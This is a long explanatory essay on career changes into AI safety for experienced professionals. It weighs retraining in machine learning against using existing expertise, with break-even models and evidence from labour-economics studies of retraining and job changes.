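# Retraining or using existing expertise when moving into AI safety late in a career

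## The two routes and the jobs they lead to

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It covers technical research on AI systems, security, policy, and running the organisations that do this work. Gertler, in *Building the field of AI safety*, counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The field is young, so few people can have had long careers in it. Some who now want to join are experienced professionals, with roughly ten or more years in another occupation.

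People who move into AI safety late in their careers have two broad routes, retraining and using existing expertise. Retraining means learning a new occupation before doing paid work in AI safety. That occupation is usually research or engineering in machine learning, the technique of building software by training it on data instead of writing out its rules. Using existing expertise means taking a role that relies mainly on skills the person already has, after studying only enough to understand the problem.

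In February 2025, a software engineer close to 50 asked for advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems. The engineer had worked in software for over 20 years, had a few publications as a research engineer, and was just starting a PhD in computer science. In the question, which appeared in *Ask a career advisor*, the engineer asked whether to continue the PhD, switch to one on AI, drop it and apply for research engineering jobs, or leave AI safety work to the next generation.

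Sudhanshu Kasewa, the adviser who replied, dismissed the last option and recommended trying direct work first. A PhD might offer chances to work on AI risk, but applying for engineering jobs is a quicker way to find out whether they suit you than spending several years on a doctorate. Kasewa's examples included open-source safety research, a software post at the UK government's AI Security Institute and security engineering at Google DeepMind. If none of these worked out, the engineer could stick with the PhD.

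This is one adviser's judgement about one unusually well-placed person, and it is conditional. Kasewa would start with direct work "unless you've gotten some evidence to suggest that you need some new skills". A programmer with research publications probably has no such evidence, since the suggested jobs are mostly programming jobs, but a tax lawyer who wants the same jobs has plenty. Whether to retrain first therefore depends on which job a person wants, and the jobs differ greatly in how much machine learning they require.

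### The jobs, and how much machine learning they take

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* divides technical research into empirical research, which runs experiments on existing AI models to find risks and ways to reduce them, and theoretical research, which uses mathematics and conceptual work to study how future systems might behave. In both, research leads choose the questions and direct a team, and contributors carry out the work. Leads need the longest preparation. The vast majority have a PhD, which takes four to six years, although some people start as contributors and move up. Theorists need less engineering and much more mathematics than empirical researchers. The Alignment Research Center, one of the few organisations hiring theoretical contributors as of 2023, was open to people with no research background who had, for example, designed algorithms or proved theorems.

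A research engineer builds and runs machine learning experiments, often to test other people's ideas. 80,000 Hours thinks a strong software engineer could apply straight away, even without a machine learning background, though having one helps. It reports two rules of thumb from employers. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted people who could, in a few weeks, write a complex new feature or fix a very serious bug in a major machine learning library. Both rules date from about 2023, and AI agents now do much of this kind of coding, so the rules are more useful as a guide to the level of skill needed than as current hiring tests.

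Security staff protect AI models and the computers that run them. At a small organisation, according to Bloomfield's *80,000 Hours career review*, their daily work is setting up security systems, checking configurations, testing for weaknesses and persuading colleagues to accept extra steps. Bloomfield advises students entering the field to consider at least one course in machine learning, which is a low bar. Guarding a leading AI company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want) takes more knowledge. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver looks for security engineers who have worked at AI companies, at the largest cloud providers or in national security, and for people who know machine learning hardware and infrastructure in depth. This is knowledge of systems, and Chaver explicitly leaves out work that relies on heavy machine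 learning research, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Policy staff need to be fluent in AI, which 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes as knowing the basics of how AI systems work, what the current proposals are and where people disagree about them, without being a frontier researcher. They also need to know how government works, including which agency does what, how a bill passes and whom a busy politician trusts. A law degree helps a lot, and senior posts often require or strongly prefer one, or else a policy master's or a relevant PhD. A lawyer who has spent fifteen years on federal regulation already has most of the knowledge and credentials that take years to acquire.

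Communications work includes journalism, video and public writing. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* sketches a typical communications lead from conversations with hiring managers: a record of good content for particular audiences, experience with large budgets, and serious engagement with AI safety. Machine learning skill is absent from the sketch. Writers who want some grounding can get it while working, since the Tarbell Fellowship teaches the fundamentals of AI journalism and pays a stipend for work in a newsroom. (A fellowship, in this field, is a fixed-term training place, usually a few months long and with a mentor.)

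The field calls operations and management staff generalists, though they may be specialists in finance or recruitment. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* describes chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, recruiting leads and programme managers. Generalists also include research managers, who plan projects, coach researchers and clear obstacles. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says research managers often don't need to be great researchers themselves. At least one employer, MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, recruits on that basis. Its advertisement for someone to lead a team of research managers, *Senior Research Manager* (2025), required three years of management, two years in a technical industry and a working knowledge of AI safety's sub-fields. It listed machine learning engineering experience only as desirable.

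Nearly all these jobs, including those that need almost no machine learning, require what employers call context, meaning familiarity with AI safety's problems, arguments and organisations. 80,000 Hours' guide to these roles gives several reasons. Senior staff make judgement calls that ordinary business logic does not settle, such as how to budget when the leadership expects drastic change within ten years, and overstretched teams have little time to teach newcomers. Well-scoped posts, such as building HR or IT systems, require less context.

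In a comment on Bloomfield's review, a practitioner gives an example of what happens without this context. A company with altruistic goals hired security contractors to keep a breach from derailing its mission, and explained this to them clearly. They still wrote the usual commercial policies, which warned staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The contractors knew security, and a machine learning course would not have helped them much. It therefore makes sense to ask separately how much machine learning and how much context a job needs.

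### Positions between the routes

Many people do some of both. The routes differ in whether the eventual job draws on newly learned skills or existing ones, and several common arrangements fall in between.

A person can study part time while keeping their job and salary, and put off the decision to move. Another option is to take a short course and then look for the same kind of work in a new setting. For example, an operations director at a charity could become one at a safety organisation. BlueDot Impact offers a free course of about 30 hours for this purpose and reports that employers see it as a strong sign of motivation, though BlueDot has an interest in promoting its own course.

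People disagree about how much study is needed. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could bring an experienced professional up to a reasonable standard on the AI safety side. It offers no evidence for this estimate, and one commenter was sceptical, but allowed that it might be enough for an operations role where the person could learn the rest over time. The commenter seems right to distinguish between roles. Ramp-up time, the time from starting to prepare until a person does useful work in the field, could plausibly be weeks for an IT manager and years for a research lead.

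Another option is a technical role close to one's old one. The engineer in the 2025 column who moved into research engineering would be learning some new methods while still using skills they had already mastered. The same would be true of someone who entered technical governance, which supplies the technical knowledge that AI policy depends on. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* uses American export controls to show why this knowledge is needed. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of AI chips above a certain performance threshold. Within months Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design but one specification changed just enough to fall below the threshold. Writing a rule that prevents such workarounds takes people who understand hardware.

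People moving into AI policy should be able to follow a machine learning paper and explain it to a senator's staff, but they don't need to be able to train a leading model. Even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington, though its holder may think it modest. A chip designer would therefore mostly need to learn about government. People who assume that entering AI safety means studying machine learning could overlook this option.

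### What changes late in a career

Much of the advice on entering the field is written for younger people, as the engineer of nearly 50 complained. The most obvious difference is the number of working years left. For someone who plans to retire at 67, a five-year PhD takes up about an eighth of the remaining career if begun at 25 and almost a third if begun at 50.

An 80,000 Hours guide argues that a PhD is only partly a delay, because students can do useful research along the way and the first couple of years on any path are mostly spent learning the basics. The first reason holds at any age, but the second is much weaker for experienced professionals, who already know the basics of one occupation and would be giving up years of fully competent work rather than years of apprenticeship. The guide also says that good personal fit matters more than a delay, which could still favour the PhD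 for someone much better suited to research than to their present work.

Forgone income is larger too. To take a fellowship, an established person has to quit a job, take a large pay cut and spend three months on something that may lead nowhere. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* calls this expectation a bit unreasonable. The commenter quoted earlier partly disagreed, arguing that a sacrifice shows commitment, but conceded that family duties can stop even a committed person. Using existing expertise does not always involve the same sacrifice. MATS offered $160,000 to $200,000 a year for its senior research manager role in Berkeley, which may be less than a technology executive earns but is paid from the first day.

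Family commitments limit time as well as money. People usually learn about the field and meet employers through courses, conferences and unpaid side projects, which are hard to fit around children and a demanding job. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* raises the worry that the present system selects for people who can endure long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. It mentions a career mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn.

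However, experienced professionals have a track record that others can check. An employer can look at the teams a manager built or the rules a lawyer drafted, but can judge a graduate only on promise. Some recruiters select people by their records. Instead of taking applications, the organisers of Praxis, a two-day introduction to AI safety for champion debaters, looked up competition results from the past decade and invited the winners. Seniority can also bring influence. 80,000 Hours (2026), introducing an interview about its new careers book, contrasts the leverage of a fresh graduate with that of a senior government official. But a track record can limit a person's options, since past donations to one American party effectively tie them to that party for many political posts.

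Retraining gives up part of this advantage. A chief operating officer's record is strong evidence of how well they would do in another operations job, but fairly weak evidence of how they would do in machine learning research, where they would compete as a beginner.

### Being hired and being useful

People who compare the two routes often merge two questions that can have different answers: which route is more likely to get a person hired, and which does more good once the person has the job.

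How much good a hire does depends on what would have happened without it. If an employer has three nearly equal candidates, the one who gets the job adds little, because the runner-up would have done almost as well. Gertler reports that this is often not the case in AI safety, where some posts draw hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and the gap between the best and second-best candidate can be large. When the gap is large, the right person adds a lot. Employers say senior management and operations posts are the hardest to fill, which would favour existing expertise if the applicants who have it also have the context.

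Gertler also argues that a small staff can bring many people into the field. BlueDot Impact has seven staff and has taught more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in AI safety. If its courses made each person in that last group only 10% likelier to join the field, that would equal almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though, and the result scales with it. The estimate also treats the careers as equally valuable.

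Someone who could become a good research lead might still do more good by retraining, even though the odds of being hired are worse and the wait is longer. 80,000 Hours thinks research leads probably do more good in general than contributors, and lead roles are the most likely to require a PhD. On either route, a job offer doesn't prove that the work would be useful. Some jobs at AI companies speed up AI development, and people in the field disagree about whether taking them does harm.

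No study has followed similar people down both routes and compared the results, on either question. The evidence that exists is indirect:

- studies of retraining and career change in other fields
- the records of training programmes
- employer surveys and job advertisements
- interviews with applicants, such as the 25 conversations, 18 of them with experienced professionals, behind *New talent is coming to AI safety*
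- first-person accounts from people who tried one route or the other
- forecasts of AI progress, which bear on how long any newly learned skill will stay valuable

Most of it concerns getting hired. Evidence on how much good people did afterwards is far thinner.

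## When years of training repay themselves

Whether retraining is worth the time it takes depends partly on how long a person will have to use what they learn. Economists treat retraining as an investment. In *Investment in Human Capital*, Becker (1962) set out the general theory that people invest in their own skills, knowledge and health to earn more later. For an adult with a job, the largest cost is often the pay they forgo while learning, rather than the fees.

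In the simplest case the whole cost, C, falls at the start, and the new skill then adds k to income every year for n years. The rate of return, r, is the number that solves

C = (k / r) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n]

The part in square brackets corrects for careers ending. If someone gives up $200,000 in pay to learn a skill that adds $20,000 a year, the return is just under 10% a year with 40 working years left and about 5.6% with 15. With ten years left, the person only gets the money back. Becker argued that this would lead the young to train more than the old even if age didn't affect people's ability to learn or their family duties. The end of working life barely affects the return on a college degree, but it matters more for investments made after about age forty.

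*The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* (Ben-Porath, 1967) extended the theory to a whole career, in which a person divides each period between earning and learning. An extra unit of skill is worth all the pay it will bring before retirement, discounted for interest and for the rate at which skills decay. If interest and decay together come to 10% a year, that unit is worth 9.8 times the yearly pay it brings with 40 years left, 8.6 times with 20 years left and 2.6 times with three. The value of learning something new therefore falls little over the first 20 years of a 40-year career, and most of the fall comes near the end.

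Skills can also go out of date before their owner retires. Becker found that training that became obsolete after two years would be equally worthwhile at every age except in the last two years before retirement. Similarly, if AI systems soon take over machine learning work, neither a 25-year-old nor a 50-year-old who retrains for AI safety will have long to use the skill, so the older person's main disadvantage is the larger salary they give up.

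Older learners may also pay more for each thing they learn. In Ben-Porath's basic model, people with more skill lose more income when they take time off work to study, but they also learn faster, and the two effects cancel out exactly. The effects might nearly cancel for a software engineer who studies machine learning, but probably not for a tax lawyer, whose time is expensive and whose knowledge of tax law does little to speed up learning linear algebra. Ben-Porath also discussed the case where they don't cancel and the cost of learning rises with experience.

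Both theories measure the return in income, though Becker counted personal satisfaction as a kind of income. People who want to work on AI safety care mostly about the benefit to others, but the same calculation works with that benefit in place of income.

### Which skills carry over

Ben-Porath's model treats all skill as the same kind, which seriously limits its use to anyone changing occupation. Becker separated general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which raises a worker's output mainly at the firm that provides it. A machinist trained in the army has general training, because the skill is also useful in a steel plant. As an example of specific training, Becker quoted the economist Alfred Marshall on a head clerk whose knowledge of one business is worth several times the clerk's salary to that business and almost nothing to anyone else.

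Most experienced professionals have both general skills and knowledge specific to their employer. A company lawyer can use her knowledge of contract law in other jobs, but knowing which colleague can approve a deal is useless once she leaves. People who move into AI safety lose the use of that specific knowledge whether or not they retrain. Those who retrain also stop using much of their general skill.

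In Becker's theory, workers in a competitive market pay for general training themselves, because an employer that paid for it would risk losing them to rivals. Machine learning is a very general skill, so on this reasoning an AI safety organisation has little commercial reason to teach it, and newcomers or a charitable funder must pay for the training. Someone who retrains and never finds a job in AI safety can still use the skill in other jobs, whereas context has little value outside AI safety.

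### Comparative advantage

The best use of one person's skills also depends on what other people can do. Economists call the relevant idea comparative advantage: people should take the jobs in which they give up the least by not doing something else. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* explains it with two invented people, who would do the following amounts of good in two jobs:

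| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

Carlie is better than Dave at both outreach and research, and each of them does more good in outreach. If outreach has room for two, both should work there, for a total of 11 units of good. If each job has room for only one person, Dave should do research, even though Carlie is better at it. Moving him out of outreach lowers the total by 3, to 8, while moving Carlie lowers it by 5, to 6.

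By the same reasoning, a capable person may be more useful outside AI research. A finance director might make a slightly better researcher than a particular graduate, but if the graduate would be a hopeless finance director, an organisation that needs both jobs done is better off with the director in finance.

This only works if people respond to each other's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie adds nothing there and should do research. In practice, applicants rarely know who else is applying. In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, West (2022) described talking to people interested in jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity. Some thought they should stay at their company because they were the best in the world at tuning its obscure database. West replied that the world sometimes needs a slightly below-average graphic designer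 at one organisation more than a brilliant database specialist at another. West advised them to apply anyway, because the hiring manager can see the other candidates.

80,000 Hours suggests asking the hiring manager how much better one would be than the next candidate, and what that candidate would do if not hired. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* offers a rougher guide, which is to look for the traits a field is short of, such as senior management in AI safety.

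### A model with a fixed deadline

A simple model puts these considerations together. Let H be the number of years of useful work a person has left, counting to retirement or to the point when AI makes the work unnecessary or too late, whichever comes first. On the retraining route, r_r is the ramp-up time, V_r the value of each year of work after that, and p the chance of being hired. On the existing-expertise route the same quantities are r_e, V_e and q. Value here means good done beyond what would have happened otherwise. Retraining is the better choice if

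p × V_r × (H − r_r) > q × V_e × (H − r_e)

Suppose retraining takes two years, preparing to use existing expertise takes six months, and the odds of being hired are the same either way. The table shows how many working years each route leaves and how much more valuable a year of the retrained work must be to break even.

| Years left (H) | Years of work after retraining | Years of work with existing expertise | Break-even value of retrained work |
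|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 19.5 | 1.08 times |
| 10 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.19 times |
| 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | retraining cannot win |

The delay from retraining hardly matters to someone with 20 years left to work. Retraining is worthwhile even if they would be only 10% more useful as a machine learning engineer than as, say, an operations manager. With three years left, the new work has to be two and a half times as valuable as the old to make up for the time spent training.

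The odds of being hired can easily matter more than the delay. If a person is twice as likely to get a job with existing expertise as with retraining, every figure in the last column doubles, to about 2.2 at 20 years and 5 at three years. Someone with a long career ahead should therefore worry less about two years of study than about whether anyone will hire them afterwards.

With retirement at 67 and no earlier deadline from AI, someone who starts a five-year PhD at 25 must afterwards do work about 1.12 times as valuable to break even, and someone who starts at 50 must do work about 1.38 times as valuable. The difference is significant but doesn't rule out a PhD at 50. A near deadline for AI would weaken the case for the PhD far more, at either age. Nobody knows when that deadline will come, so a careful user of the model would try several values of H.

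### Training early or working early

The model treats every year of work as equally valuable. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the value of work can depend heavily on when people do it. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and AI was a main example in the essay.

Ord called one reason to do work late "nearsightedness", meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone could spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then find that another kind mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy was the better approach. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

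Other efforts are worth more when they come early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by correcting course sooner. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought an early hour of it could bring in a hundred hours of later work. Some research must also go through many stages in order, although Ord was unsure how far ahead it needed to start. Self-improvement is also worth more early, because a person who gets a degree sooner has longer to use it. Ord concluded that people should focus more on skills, influence and growth over the following decade, and more on research into specific risks after that.

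This apparent case for retraining depended on when advanced AI was expected. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. Two years of study is a small part of that time, but it would be most of the time left if human-level AI were three years away.

Ord also counted something as self-improvement only if it lasted and took little upkeep. Political influence could qualify, and Ord listed it among the resources that stay useful whatever the final problem turns out to be. Detailed knowledge of one machine learning technique is much less likely to qualify, and choosing which technique to learn is itself a nearsighted guess. Experienced professionals have also already followed much of this advice by spending years building skills. The reason to build those skills early was to have time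 to use them.

Ord's later essay, *Broad Timelines* (2026), is more favorable to direct work. He suggests that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable. In the model, the years spent retraining would then be worth more than the years left afterward, so the break-even figures above are too low. Ord still thinks the field underrates slow projects, including PhDs and major career changes. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time even after allowing for uncertainty about when AI will transform the world.

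### If a few people do most of the good

The best argument for retraining is that averages may be misleading. Suppose someone who retrains has a 1 in 20 chance of becoming an exceptional researcher and otherwise achieves nothing. If one year as an exceptional researcher is worth 50 years of using their existing expertise, each year of work after retraining is worth 2.5 times as much on average. That is enough to break even with three years left, and far more than enough with 20.

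*How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Rogers-Smith, 2022) gives some support to this. Rogers-Smith reports that most people in alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend, think anyone who can set good, original research agendas should do so. He calls this a high bar and names Paul Christiano and Chris Olah as people who have met it.

However, Rogers-Smith argues in the same guide that it is probably better to do great work in policy, security or a support role than mediocre technical work, "because impact is heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people account for much of the total. If the best people in both occupations are 50 times as valuable as the rest, the better choice is the occupation in which a person is more likely to be among the best. Someone with a 1 in 20 chance of excelling at research and a 1 in 5 chance of excelling in their current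 occupation would do better to stay, however many years they have left.

Experienced professionals usually have better evidence about their chances in their own occupation than in a new one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, built career advice around this kind of evidence in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021), written for people who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. Karnofsky starts from aptitudes, such as running organisations, advancing within government or explaining ideas to a particular audience, rather than from a particular job or cause. People can develop an aptitude almost anywhere. They can judge their progress by promotions, performance reviews and what close colleagues would say in a reference, and someone 15 years into a career already has most of this evidence.

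Successif, an organisation that advises experienced professionals, applies the approach to people moving into AI safety. Its example is a project manager who is remarkably good at keeping people focused and could make an AI evaluation organisation more effective. Successif might advise someone who wants to audit AI systems to take an ordinary auditing job first, to become a stronger candidate. Karnofsky also warns that a strong aptitude does not guarantee a job in the field, and a person could too easily take the advice as permission to change nothing.

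The disagreement therefore depends on whether the best researchers achieve much more than the best managers, lawyers and officials, and on how likely a given person is to join either group. If one original research agenda can redirect a whole field while an excellent finance director improves one organisation, the 50 does not cancel out. Such a difference is plausible, but neither guide measures how unequal impact is in any of these occupations.

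The argument for retraining also underestimates how long it takes. The exceptional contributions come mostly from research leads, who usually have PhDs, so two years of preparation is too short. With five years of preparation, the new work must be 1.45 times as valuable as the old work if 15 years remain, and 5.5 times as valuable if six remain. If only five remain, no time is left for the new work. Rogers-Smith similarly thinks a PhD looks like a poor choice if human-level AI is five years away, but that the delay matters less if it is 15 years away.

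### Learning, working and trying at the same time

The model assumes that people first learn and then work, but many do both at once. Ben-Porath admitted that learning on the job is too common to ignore, and Becker (1975) argued that taking a job with more to learn and lower starting pay is an investment, like going back to school. Machine learning seems well suited to learning on the job. *AGI safety career advice* says that newcomers from physics and mathematics tend to overestimate how much theory they need. First-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to begin research in deep learning, the dominant kind of machine learning, and they can fill the gaps as they go. Coding skill is a much more important prerequisite. Rogers-Smith quotes a view from the AI company Anthropic that long experience of writing code is the hard part and "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that." For a strong programmer,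 r_r might be closer to six months than to two years, which would remove most of the difference between the routes, but a lawyer who has never programmed gains much less.

Some people, including PhD students, do useful work during their training. Ignoring the odds of being hired, suppose a trainee is half as useful during two years of training as afterwards. The trainee then loses only one year's worth of work. With three years left, the new work must be 1.25 times as valuable to break even, instead of 2.5 times. With 20 years left, this threshold barely changes.

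p, q and both values of V are guesses, which a person can improve before committing. Karnofsky suggests trying a junior role in an institution before taking a graduate degree to advance in it. Rogers-Smith's test for people considering a PhD in machine learning is whether they could, within six to twelve months of full-time research, be first author of a workshop paper and roughly third author of a paper at a major conference. Someone who fails that test loses at most a year, much less time than if they had found out in the fourth year of a doctorate.

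Applying for jobs that use existing skills is also a test, and the time it takes matters more when fewer years are left. Someone with 20 years left who spends six months applying and then retrains for two years gets 17.5 years of new work instead of 18, a loss of less than 3%. For someone with three years left, retraining leaves only one year of new work, and six months of applying would use up half of it.

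## Studies of retraining and career change in other fields

The break-even figures above depend on how much a new skill is worth, how likely it is to lead to a job and how much of an old skill remains useful after a career change. Labour economists have measured all three in other occupations. They nearly always measure results in earnings, which are a fair guide to whether employers found someone useful but a poor guide to how much good that person does.

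### What older workers gain from going back to college

*Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003) followed more than 65,000 people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s after at least three years with one employer. The study matched 14 years of their earnings records to transcripts from 25 community colleges, which offer single courses as well as two-year degrees. About 10,400 of these people completed at least one course around the time they lost their job, and roughly half of them were 35 or older.

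The older students gained about as much from each year of study as the younger ones. A full academic year raised long-term earnings by about 8% for older men and 10% for older women, compared with similar displaced workers who took no courses. Students earned less than the comparison group at first, but they overtook it within about a year of leaving college, and their lead kept growing for up to ten years.

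The subject people studied mattered more than their age. A year of science, mathematics, health or technical courses raised earnings by about 10% for older men and 21% for older women, while a year of other courses raised them by only 3 to 5%. This is mildly encouraging for a 50-year-old who wants to learn machine learning, although a community college mathematics course is much less advanced than AI research.

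Older students still got a lower return overall, because they gave up more pay and had fewer years left to benefit. Older men's earnings fell by about $12,350 for each academic year of study. If half of that drop was a true cost of studying, each dollar older students invested returned $1.69 to $3.05, compared with $3.07 to $5.40 for younger students.

Jacobson and colleagues counted only half of the drop in students' earnings as a cost of retraining because they could not tell why earnings fell. Some students may have turned down work to study, and others may have studied because they could not find work. Once public subsidies are included, the yearly return on retraining older workers is about 11% if studying cost them no earnings, but for older men it is only 1.4% if the whole drop counts. Someone who resigns from a good job to study machine learning certainly gives up the salary, so the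 lower figure fits them better.

The gains are also measured against what newly laid-off workers would have earned without studying. Ten years after losing their jobs, the older workers in Washington still earned well below their old pay, while the younger ones had caught up. An 8% gain on a reduced wage is not evidence that an employed professional would benefit from leaving a job to study.

These workers were not randomly assigned to college, and those who enrolled presumably expected to benefit. Only 11% of the older men took a course, compared with 17% of the younger men. To check their method, Jacobson and colleagues tested whether courses appeared to affect earnings before the students had taken them. They did, so the method had not fully separated the effect of study from differences between the workers. Those who went on to study most had earned more than expected before losing their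 jobs and less than expected just afterwards. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, and the economists had no reason to think the result was more likely to be too high than too low.

The sample also left out anyone who went more than two years without either recorded earnings or college courses. Some of them had probably moved to another state or become self-employed, but others may have retrained and never found work, and those are the people someone considering a career break most needs to know about. The estimated gains are smaller when the whole group is put back in.

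### Training that leads to a job

Randomised trials address the problem that people who choose to enrol in retraining may differ from those who don't. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four such trials, with 6,465 participants in total. The trials covered eight American programmes, each of which trained low-income people for jobs in a particular industry, such as information technology or health care. The programmes screened applicants and then offered places at random to some of those who passed. The rest could look for training elsewhere.

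In the year after training, people who had been offered a place earned 14 to 38% more than those who had not. Three of the trials followed people for longer, and gains of 12 to 34% remained at the last count, between five and eleven years after the start. Gains from earlier training programmes had tended to fade. The averages hide large differences between programmes, as these four show:

| Programme | Jobs it trained for | Length | Effect on earnings |
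|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | Information technology | 15 weeks | 31% higher in years 2 and 3 |
| Year Up | Information technology, business and finance | 6 months of classes, then a 6-month internship | 34% higher in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care, including nursing | 1 to 3 years | Slightly lower in years 1 and 2, 15% higher in year 11 |
| St. Nick's Alliance | Pest control and environmental clean-up | 5 to 12 weeks | No effect in years 2 and 3 |

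The value of the training depended heavily on the job it led to. St. Nick's raised the share of people working in its target industries from 10% to 21%, but those industries paid no better than the alternatives. Per Scholas raised the share working in information technology from 18% to 60%, and that work paid much more.

Students on Project Quest's long course earned less for two years, and their gains probably did not exceed the programme's costs until about the ninth year. Per Scholas, a shorter course, cost about $4,500 more per person than the services the control group used, and raised earnings by almost $29,000 over five years. Someone with only five years left to work would have done much better with Per Scholas.

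Screening cannot explain these gains, because the people who didn't get a place had passed the same screening. To pass, applicants had to reach a certain level in reading and mathematics, attend interviews and, in some programmes, pass a drug test. Nobody knows how well the training would have worked for people who failed.

Programme staff also asked employers which skills they needed, recommended trainees to them and helped to sort out problems after trainees started work. Katz and colleagues think this helped people whom those employers would normally have ignored. Each programme combined training with introductions, so the trials cannot show how much either would have achieved alone.

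Two providers came close to testing whether people should train before or after starting a job. At first they tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before training them, but staff thought this worked badly and largely gave it up. Later participants, nearly all of whom trained first, gained somewhat more, but the difference could be due to chance and nobody had randomised the order. The result has little bearing on whether experienced professionals, such as security engineers or lawyers, should retrain before applying, because they already have plenty of skills to offer an employer. The participants were mostly out of work and had no degree, so they had few skills to offer without training.

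More recent trials have had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year. A health care programme at Pima Community College greatly increased the number of people who gained qualifications but had not detectably raised their earnings by the third year, although Project Quest's results were similar at that stage. Three other health care programmes had no detectable effect on earnings within three years. Participants in those three received little more training than the control groups found for themselves, and the programmes aimed at lower-paid jobs than Project Quest did.

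Like the successful programmes, AI safety fellowships select their applicants and introduce them to people in the field, but they lack comparison groups. Experienced professionals also give up far more pay to attend than the trainees at Per Scholas did, since the control group there earned less than $16,000 a year.

For anyone who cares about the total good done rather than their own career, trials can also overstate the benefit of retraining. They compare people who got a place with people who did not, so they count a job as a gain even if the trainee took it from someone equally good. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment in which the gains from help with job hunting came mostly at the expense of other job seekers where unemployment was high, but not where it was low. AI safety is hard to compare with either case because it has many applicants but few suitable ones. Training therefore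 adds much only if it turns someone into one of those few.

### How far the new job is from the old one

Experienced professionals who change jobs without retraining also lose the use of some of their skills, and how much they lose depends on how similar the two jobs are. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, argued that many skills are specific to tasks rather than to occupations. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker can use more of their existing skills than one who becomes a baker.

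To measure this, they used German surveys that asked about 30,000 employees at a time which of 19 tasks they did at work, from repairing and cleaning to teaching and planning. For each of 64 occupations they calculated q_j, the share of workers who did task j. The distance between occupations A and B is then

distance = 1 − Σ(q_jA × q_jB) / √(Σq_jA² × Σq_jB²)

where each sum runs over all 19 tasks. The distance is 0 if people in both occupations do the same tasks in the same proportions and 1 if they have no tasks in common. Printers and paper makers are almost identical, at 0.002. Bankers and unskilled construction workers are the furthest apart. The model assumes that experience carries over in proportion to closeness, so ten years in one occupation count for roughly eight after a move of 0.2 and two after a move of 0.8.

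Gathmann and Schönberg combined this measure with the job histories of more than 100,000 German men between 1975 and 2001. They estimated that a graduate who lost his job after ten years in an occupation would lose 12.3% of his wage if he moved to a similar one and 30.1% if he moved to a very different one. "Similar" here means closer than 90% of the moves people made, and "very different" means further than 90% of them. Both losses include about ten percentage points that don't depend on how similar the new occupation is, because some knowledge is useless outside the old one.

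On these figures, someone who makes a distant move starts on about 20% lower pay than someone who makes a near one. If each year of study added 8% to earnings, as it did for the older men in Washington, closing the gap would take about three years of study. This estimate combines data from two countries and two very different groups of workers, so it is rough, but it suggests that a short course will rarely make up for the lower starting pay of a distant move.

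The 12.3% and 30.1% are calculations from a statistical model, not average losses observed in two groups of men. The underlying estimates are for men who lost their jobs when a plant closed. This reduces the bias that arises because people choose their moves, but does not remove it, since the men still chose where to go next. Most of them had worked for less than eight years, so the figures are weak evidence about losses after twenty years of work.

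Still, other patterns in the data fit the idea. A graduate's old wage predicted his new wage fairly well after a near move, but hardly at all after the most distant ones. Graduates also made shorter moves as they gained experience, as one would expect if they had more to lose. *How general is human capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010), the published version of the study, attributed up to 52% of wage growth to skills tied to tasks.

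By this measure, an operations director who moves from a hospital charity to an AI safety organisation hardly moves, and a software engineer who becomes a research engineer moves only a little. A barrister would move a long way to become a machine learning researcher, but not to draft AI regulation. The measure doesn't account for context, so it would count the contractors who wrote ordinary commercial security policies for an altruistic company as a perfect match.

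Some of the losses from changing jobs are unrelated to skill. Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold (2023) summarise earlier research in which workers who lost their jobs when a workplace closed still earned 10 to 15% less than expected fifteen years later. Their skills may not have suited their new jobs, or they may have lost an employer who paid unusually well. People who move into AI safety by choice can wait for a suitable post before they resign, so they should suffer less from a poor match, though they may well have to accept lower pay.

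### Changing the topic or changing the tasks

Scientists' new work also seems to have less impact the further they move from their past research, an effect Hill and colleagues call the pivot penalty. This is the most direct warning for a researcher in another field who plans to start again in AI safety.

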